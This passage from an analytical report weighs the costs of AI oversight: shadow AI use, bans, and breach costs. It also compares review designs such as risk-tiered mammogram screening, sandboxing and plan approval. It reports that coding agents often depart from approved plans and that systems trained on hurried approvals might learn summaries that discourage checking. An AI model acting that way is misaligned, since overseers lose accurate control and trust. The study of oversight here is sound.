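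Over the same year, the number of people using these AI services tripled in the average organisation. The table combines the two results, starting from 100 users. Its figures are approximate because the tripling and the shares may be averages over organisations of very different sizes.

| Accounts used | A year earlier | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 74 | 114 |
| Both | 4 | 27 |
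| Employer-managed only | 21 | 159 |
| All AI users | 100 | 300 |

The number of people using a personal account therefore rose from 78 to 141, even though their share of all users fell by 31 percentage points. The higher number would concern a security manager worried about how many people might leak data, while the lower share would encourage a manager who wants to know whether people prefer the approved tool once they have it.

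The share of users with both personal and managed accounts grew mainly because more people had managed accounts. Among people with managed accounts, 16% also used a personal account a year earlier (4 out of 25), and 15% did in the latest figures (9 out of 62). Netskope, however, takes the growing overlap as a sign that managed tools still lack the convenience or features that users want. Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations* reports a similar shift in Europe, where the overlap rose from 7% to 15% of users. As a share of people with managed accounts, it fell from 25% to 21%.

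On the networks these records cover, roughly four in five people with a managed account, or more, don't also use a personal one. The true share is probably lower because the records miss AI use on personal phones. For the same reason, network records are a poor test of a strict rule. If a company blocks personal accounts and its staff switch to their phones, recorded unapproved AI use falls even though the actual amount hasn't changed.

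Netskope says that blocking works, and reports that 90% of organisations block at least some AI apps. Its evidence is that the number of AI apps it tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600, while the average organisation went from using six apps to eight. Most organisations would never have used most of the new apps, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many people a block stops or what those people do next.

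### Why people use unapproved tools

Oversight drives people to shadow AI only if a control's burden makes them leave the approved tool, or keeps them from getting one, and they then turn to another AI tool instead of doing the work by hand. The 54% of people WalkMe reported went back to manual work at least some of the time. A burdensome control could therefore reduce AI use without leading to any shadow AI.

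Surveys of why people use unapproved AI rarely isolate the burden of controls. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports that 60% of respondents to BlackFog's survey said they would accept the security risks of unapproved tools to work faster or meet deadlines. "Faster" could mean faster than using an approved tool with its reviews and filters, which would be productivity lost to oversight. It could also mean faster than working by hand, a reason to use AI whether or not the company had controls. In the same survey, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if no approved option exists, but this doesn't show how people respond to an approved tool that is burdensome to use.

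The lack of an approved tool comes up repeatedly in more detailed research. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 357 Swedish physicians who used AI in late 2023 and early 2024. Those who described unapproved use mostly used ChatGPT on personal accounts and private devices. They used it for second opinions on rare cases, for paperwork and for keeping up with research, and said it made up for gaps in their hospitals' systems. The survey excluded physicians who didn't use AI, so it can't show how many wanted to use it but didn't because of the rules.

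*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reports similar causes from interviews with people in critical infrastructure. Participants blamed delays in deploying approved tools, the small number of tools available and uncertainty about what the approval covered. One described employees using approved software, with data they were allowed to see, for purposes nobody had assessed. These employees may not have known they were doing anything wrong.

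Oversight can lower productivity by keeping AI tools from employees. If an employee asked for a chatbot in March and the legal department still has the request in June, slow review is the cause. The governance surveys suggest that such waits can exceed a month for high-risk uses. If nobody asked for the tool, or the finance department refused to pay for it, removing the review would not make it available. The Swedish physicians lacked tools partly because EU law requires AI intended for diagnosis or treatment to pass an assessment before clinical use.

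The approved tool may also be worse than the unapproved one. In WalkMe's survey, 88% of executives said their employees had adequate tools, but only 21% of workers agreed. If an employer bought a weak model to save money, the tool's weakness isn't a cost of oversight. But if it bought a good model and then added a filter that blocks ordinary questions, those false blocks are a cost of oversight, and they may lead some frustrated employees to use unapproved tools.

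Developers who switch off permission prompts are responding more directly to a control, but they usually stay in the approved tool. The company loses the protection of the prompts but can still see which tool they use, keep the logs and change the settings.

### The compliance budget

An older theory from computer security explains why the burden of a control might matter even when each request is small. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They concluded that employees weigh the effort of complying against its benefits and will tolerate only a limited amount of effort, beyond which compliance declines.

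Suppose an employee will tolerate 30 minutes of security chores a week. Passwords and logins take 15 minutes, and labelling confidential files takes another 10. A new rule requires the employee to request permission whenever an AI tool needs a client document, which adds 10 minutes. The total is now 35 minutes, so the employee starts to skip something, perhaps the AI request or the file labels.

In Huang and colleagues' model of delegation, a worker skips a check when it isn't worth the effort. Under the compliance budget, unrelated chores also affect whether the worker complies. A company could therefore reduce AI workarounds by simplifying its login system, without changing its AI rules. Adding an AI control that seems trivial on its own could increase workarounds. Beautement and colleagues recommend treating people's willingness to comply as limited and reserving it for the rules that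 matter most. For AI, that would mean requiring approval to upload client data but not to reword a memo.

The theory fits the complaints people make about AI controls, but 17 interviews can't establish how large the budget is or even that a fixed threshold exists, and nobody has measured one for AI. The theory also explains avoiding effort better than it explains seeking a benefit. An employee who writes a password on a sticky note is mostly avoiding a nuisance, but using an unapproved chatbot may save an hour on a report. Saving that hour is a reason to break the rule even for someone who has no other security chores and all 30 minutes left.

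### Bans, new tools and relaxed rules

Changes in the rules show what people do, so they are better evidence than the reasons people give. The clearest case is Italy's ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023, when OpenAI blocked access from the country for about four weeks after the privacy regulator acted against the service. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that the ban reduced Italian software developers' productivity by 8.7% in its first week.

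People also looked for ways around the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Google searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, jumped in Italy on the first working day after the ban and returned to normal over the next three days. Use of Tor, a network that can also hide a user's location, rose too. Individual productivity recovered fairly quickly, which is consistent with some people regaining access. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on work devices, so much of the circumvention may have happened on private ones.

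This is fairly good evidence that some people will get around a ban on a tool they already use, and that a company might not notice. It is weaker evidence about employers' controls. The searches came from all Italian internet users, including students, and a search doesn't prove that anyone got around the ban. People who evade a government's ban also run little risk of being fired. A review only adds a few minutes or days, so people who would evade a ban might put up with one.

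Companies sometimes ban AI because of shadow AI, so simply comparing unapproved use at companies with and without bans is misleading. *Detecting Shadow AI* recounts that Samsung banned generative AI in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. A later survey might have found both a strict rule and a history of unapproved use at Samsung, even though the unapproved use came first.

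Netskope's records suggest that supplying an approved tool reduces reliance on personal accounts. But companies often block rival tools at about the same time. One interviewee in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* said the company would "probably block" an unapproved tool after giving staff an approved version. If personal use then falls, nobody can tell how much of the fall is due to the approved tool and how much to the block.

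A rollout at a single organisation could separate the two. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* describes a children's hospital that launched its own chatbot in November 2023 so that staff could use AI securely with patient information. A hospital launching such a chatbot could give it to half its departments first, keep its blocking rules unchanged, and compare how often each half visits public chatbots. An anonymous survey could ask about public chatbot use on personal phones.

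The evidence on relaxed rules is thinner still, and indirect. Each year IBM studies organisations that have had a data breach. Among those with an AI-related incident, 68% lacked an AI governance policy in the 2026 report, up from 63% the year before, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Over the same period, incidents involving shadow AI became more than twice as common, rising from 20% to 43%. They should have become slightly less common if governance policies were the main cause of shadow AI. The figures therefore don't support the idea that companies have shadow AI mainly because they control AI too tightly, but they don't prove that governance policies prevent it either. AI use was growing quickly in any case, the two reports cover different breaches, and a company can have a policy without making anyone wait for approval.

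### How much harm shadow AI does

IBM's reports are also the main source of figures on harm. In 2025, breaches cost organisations with a lot of shadow AI $670,000 more on average than those with little or none, according to Help Net Security's *Average global data breach cost now $4.44 million* (2025). In 2026, incidents involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, Baker Donelson reports, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. If shadow AI was involved in 43% of breaches, the rest averaged about $4.69 million, or $700,000 less.

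The difference may not be due to shadow AI. Organisations with a lot of it may be larger, hold more data or have weaker overall security, any of which could make a breach more expensive. All 602 organisations in the latest report had suffered a breach (IBM, 2026), so it can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely, and the 43% isn't the chance that a company with shadow AI will have one. IBM sells security software, though the Ponemon Institute carried out the research.

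Netskope counts a much more frequent event: people sending sensitive data to an AI app in violation of company policy. The average organisation in its data has 223 such incidents a month. Source code accounts for 42% of these violations and regulated data, such as health or financial records, for 32%. These incidents expose data, but most may never lead to a loss. The count also includes violations involving approved tools.

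Those incidents doubled in a year, but prompts rose sixfold, so violations per prompt fell by about two-thirds. Netskope argues that the true number is higher because half of organisations have no enforceable data protection policy for AI apps and so wouldn't detect a violation. That could make the count too low in both years, but it would explain the falling rate only if detection had got worse or if use had grown fastest where nobody was checking.

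A company deciding how strict to be needs to know how much shadow AI raises the chance of a breach, and that figure is missing. Suppose 300 employees each save an hour a week, worth $60, by using unapproved tools for 48 weeks a year (all invented figures), which adds up to $864,000 a year. If the company has a 5% chance of a breach each year, and shadow AI makes a breach $700,000 more expensive, the expected extra cost is $35,000 a year. To cancel out the remaining $829,000, shadow AI would also have to raise the annual chance of a breach by about 15 percentage points, at $5.39 million per breach.

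This may be why 62% of the executives in WalkMe's survey thought people overstate the risk of shadow AI compared with the risk of not using AI, even though 78% wanted to discipline employees for using shadow AI. But this calculation compares shadow AI with no AI. If an approved tool would save the same hour, the company gains nothing from the extra risk. It could spend up to $864,000 a year on the approved tool and its oversight before going without AI became cheaper. The calculation also leaves out harm that never appears as a breach, such as a wrong figure from an unapproved chatbot that nobody knew to check.

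## Trials and comparisons of cheaper oversight designs

A company that supplies an approved AI tool still has to decide how much of the tool's work people should check. Checking less saves time but may let more errors through. The best evidence on this trade-off comes from breast cancer screening, where a large randomised trial measured both effects.

### Risk-tiered review in breast screening

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (breast X-ray). Only about five in 1,000 women screened have cancer, so most of these readings find nothing. Risk-tiered review gives more scrutiny to cases judged risky and less, or none, to the rest. In Sweden's MASAI trial, an AI system decided which mammograms needed a second reader.

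The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure. The AI gave each mammogram in the AI-supported group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 or more, radiologists first read the images unaided and then turned on marks showing suspicious areas. A radiologist always decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

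The table combines the full screening results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results on missed cancers from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues).

| Outcome | Two readers | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
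| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Women called back who didn't have cancer | 765 | 772 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings, because only 7.2% of mammograms scored 10. They also found more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms.

Interval cancers are diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years of the last one. They include cancers that screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did.

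The trial can't show that tiering itself led to the extra cancer detections, since the AI also marked suspicious areas. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Dropping the second reader would therefore probably have meant finding fewer cancers if the AI hadn't helped the first. A company that removes a second reviewer without giving the first one better information shouldn't expect the same result.

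The 44% saving is in the number of readings. Lång and colleagues didn't measure reading time, but estimated that, at 50 readings an hour, the reduction for the first 80,000 women would have saved one radiologist 4.6 months. The true saving may be smaller than this, because the mammograms that still had two readers were probably among the slower ones to read.

The radiologists don't seem to have accepted the AI's warnings automatically. They were told to call back women whose scores were in roughly the top 1%, except for obvious false alarms, but they called back only 38.9% of the women with those scores.

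MASAI reduced two readers to one. Many companies have only one reviewer, so removing one would leave low-risk work with none. The trial didn't test having no reviewer, but its first analysis gives some idea of what would happen.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

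If radiologists had skipped the mammograms that scored 1 to 7, they would have avoided about two-thirds of their remaining readings but missed six of the 244 cancers they found. A screening programme might not accept that miss rate for cancer, though a company might accept it for typing errors in internal memos.

The result also depends on a good risk score. The AI's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, with biopsies to confirm the cancers. Few companies have comparable records of which AI outputs turned out to be wrong. A score can also work well overall but badly for one kind of case. AI-supported reading found 31 invasive lobular cancers, compared with 40 under double reading, though that difference could be due to chance.

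Experienced radiologists did most of the reading, all of which took place at one centre with one AI system. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial's analyses didn't cover overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Even so, the trial's evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the other designs below.

### Sandboxing

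Claude Code, like Codex, can run commands in a sandbox, so that only those reaching outside it need permission. According to *Sandboxing*, part of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the operating system lets sandboxed commands change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved internet addresses.

Anthropic launched this feature in 2025 and reported that it cut permission prompts by 84%, a figure repeated in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The reduction in reviewing time was probably smaller, since in Yan's experiment reviewing time fell by only 16% when an AI model removed 44% of prompts.

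The sandbox's protection doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. If an agent tries to delete a folder outside the project, the operating system stops it, even if the developer has approved 50 prompts that afternoon and stopped reading them. The sandbox also fits how some developers already think about permission, and in interviews by Salerno and colleagues, several wanted agents to stay within a particular file or folder.

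However, the sandbox doesn't check whether the actions it allows are sensible. An agent can still delete project files or write bad code, and data can leak through an approved website. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* (2025), Simon Willison described the web version as effectively a sandboxed form of bypass mode. This setup is reasonable if the developer can restore the project from a copy, but a poor choice if the folder holds the only copy of a client's records.

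Sandboxes also take time to set up. Some programs don't work inside them, and each exception a developer adds weakens the protection. The 84% figure doesn't include that work or measure how much harm occurred with or without the sandbox.

### Approving a plan in advance

Plan modes like Claude Code's can also replace step-by-step permission prompts with a single review. A person approves or corrects the agent's plan, and the agent then carries it out without asking again. This lets the person correct a misunderstanding before the agent has built anything on it.

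The time saved depends on the length of the task. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took about 16 seconds to answer a short permission prompt, so a five-minute plan review takes as long as answering about 18 prompts. The review could save time on a job with 30 prompts but would waste time on one with two. Two of the ten software practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) said planning could slow down small changes.

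Six of the ten also said that they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them straight away. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One spent under five minutes on a plan but then read the code line by line, which is a sensible way to divide the effort. Another skipped a section that would have saved 30 minutes during deployment if they had read it.

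As with permission prompts, approval rates don't measure how common this is. Felder and colleagues cite HULA, a deployed coding system whose users approved 82% of its plans, while Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown.

Felder and colleagues built a tool that turns the plan into a structured document. It shows the agent's assumptions and lets the developer comment on each part or add tests that the finished work must pass. Sixteen developers used this tool and the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code or Codex. With the new tool, they reported more control, and a larger share of their corrections concerned what the software should do and how to verify it. They also took longer. Less rework might make up for the extra time, but the study doesn't establish this.

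Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs of coding agents in which the agents often departed from the plans they were told to follow, and poor plans led to worse results than no plan. A developer who assumes the finished work matches the approved plan could therefore miss unapproved changes. Companies still need some check on the result, so plan approval is a better substitute for permission prompts than for code review.

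Standing rules also let people decide earlier, but in Yan's experiment they mostly postponed the decision. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under those rules.

### Reviewing a random sample

A company can also check a random share of the AI's output and release the rest unchecked. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 letters a week, 20 of which contain a serious error, and each letter takes 20 minutes to check. Checking all of them takes about 333 hours. Checking a random 100 takes about 33 hours but catches only two of the 20 errors on average, even if the reviewer spots every error in those 100 letters.

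Random sampling is a poor way to stop individual errors. In MASAI's first analysis, the 7% of mammograms that the AI scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers found, whereas a random 7% would have contained about 18.

Sampling is good for finding out how often the AI goes wrong, but it suits frequent, repairable mistakes much better than rare disasters. An error that affects 5% of letters has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100. As with the hospitals' drug alerts, the company can then correct the cause, which protects the letters nobody read. But an error that affects one letter in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the same sample.

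Sampling also makes risk-tiered review safer. If a company reads only the outputs that its software scores as risky, it never learns about serious errors in the low-scoring ones. Reading a few low-scoring outputs each week would show whether the software is missing a common problem.

### Limits on each reviewer's workload

A workload limit caps the number of cases one reviewer may handle before stopping or passing the rest to someone else. It doesn't reduce the total amount of reading. If 200 requests arrive each day and nobody may review more than 50 a day, the company must have four reviewers, reduce the number of requests or let the queue grow.

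Spreading reviews across several people should improve their attention. In Turan's fatigue model, one simulated reviewer with a capacity of 25 actions handled all 125 and let through 57% of the dangerous ones. By the same formula, five fresh reviewers handling 25 actions each would in theory stop all the dangerous actions, with the same total number of reviews.

Real reviewers would do much worse, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of planted commands even early in a session. Limits probably help more with work that people examine closely when fresh, such as contracts. The model and Anthropic's experiment suggest that workload matters, but neither tested a limit in a workplace.

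### Displays of requirements and assumptions

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display at Microsoft Research that showed reviewers what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Such displays are meant to make each review quicker, but this one didn't clearly improve speed or accuracy. Reviewers caught more harmful requests with Hossain and colleagues' fuller displays, but took longer to read them. Better displays may therefore be worth using to catch more errors, but companies shouldn't expect them to save time.

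A display can also repeat the agent's mistakes. One participant in the Microsoft studies read in the log that the agent had put three items in an online shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. A link to the cart would have been more useful than a clearer summary of the log.

### The objection that people leave the loop

Most of these designs either reduce the number of things people review or change when people review them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that current designs overlook how people think and pay attention. A reviewer has to follow the agent's plan, remember what it has done, foresee harm and know the work well enough to spot a mistake. They argue that relying on an agent weakens these abilities because people lose track of the details and get less practice, so they are least prepared when something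 unusual needs their judgement.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the more an automated system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over. A sandbox that removes 84% of prompts could have this effect if the developer sees only the rare, difficult requests and no longer knows what led to them.

Mitchell and colleagues add that approvals from tired users could make future AI systems harder to oversee. If developers train a system on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the system may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and have not measured it.

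Some evidence suggests that people's skills decline when they use AI. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study compared results before and after, so other changes could explain the fall. MASAI is more reassuring about reviewers' willingness to disagree with AI, but it lasted less than two years. It also involved mostly experienced radiologists, so it can't show how well people who trained with AI from the start would read mammograms. Lång and colleagues themselves warn that reliance on AI could grow over time.

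Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the job. Their suggestions include:

- asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's
- grouping related actions so that a person can judge them together
- planting known errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention
- giving reviewers breaks, rotating them between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI
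- removing output targets that reward quick approval, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving

Many of these proposals would make oversight take more time. A reviewer who must first reach an independent view may have to do much of the task by hand, and practising without AI gives up some of the time it would have saved. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance, which could have side effects. The freelancers in Almog's study, for example, rejected good advice when an evaluator could see how much they relied on AI. Mitchell's paper draws on research about attention and automation but doesn't test the proposals together.

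Supporters of these designs can reply that approval by tired reviewers protects very little. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so replacing such prompts with a sandbox or an automated check loses little human protection. This is a strong argument against routine prompts. Clicking "approve" on a one-line command is also a poor way to practice the skills that Mitchell and colleagues want to preserve.

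But the reply doesn't justify removing people from decisions they examine well, or show that people will use the time saved to examine the remaining decisions more carefully. Yan's participants blocked no more of the unrequested actions when they saw fewer prompts. Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need it, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. A company could remove routine prompts and use part of the time saved for planted errors, practice and careful review of high-stakes work.

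### The designs compared

The savings below are in different units, so a larger percentage doesn't necessarily mean more time saved.

| Design | Saving | Loss of protection | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-tiered review, with one reader or two | 44% fewer readings | None found; screening caught more cancers | Strong: large randomised trial in ordinary screening, at one centre |
| Sandboxing | 84% fewer prompts | Unmeasured; harm inside the limits can still happen | Limited: in use at work, but the figure is the developer's own |
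| Plan-level approval | Unmeasured; the structured version took longer | Unmeasured; people skim plans and agents depart from them | Limited: in use at work, with interviews and a 16-person experiment |
| Standing rules | 39% fewer prompts, but no reliable time saving | Blocked 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than step-by-step approval | Moderate: 113-person experiment with a simulated assistant |
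| Random 10% sample | 90% less reading | Misses about 90% of the errors that full review would catch | Calculated; hospitals have used expert review of selected cases to find faulty alerts |
| Workload limits | No less reading; may need more reviewers | Should reduce misses | Weak: a model with an assumed fatigue curve, and indirect experimental evidence |
| Requirements and assumptions display | 5% less time, possibly due to chance | No clear change in accuracy; more confidence in missed errors | Weak: 12-person experiment |
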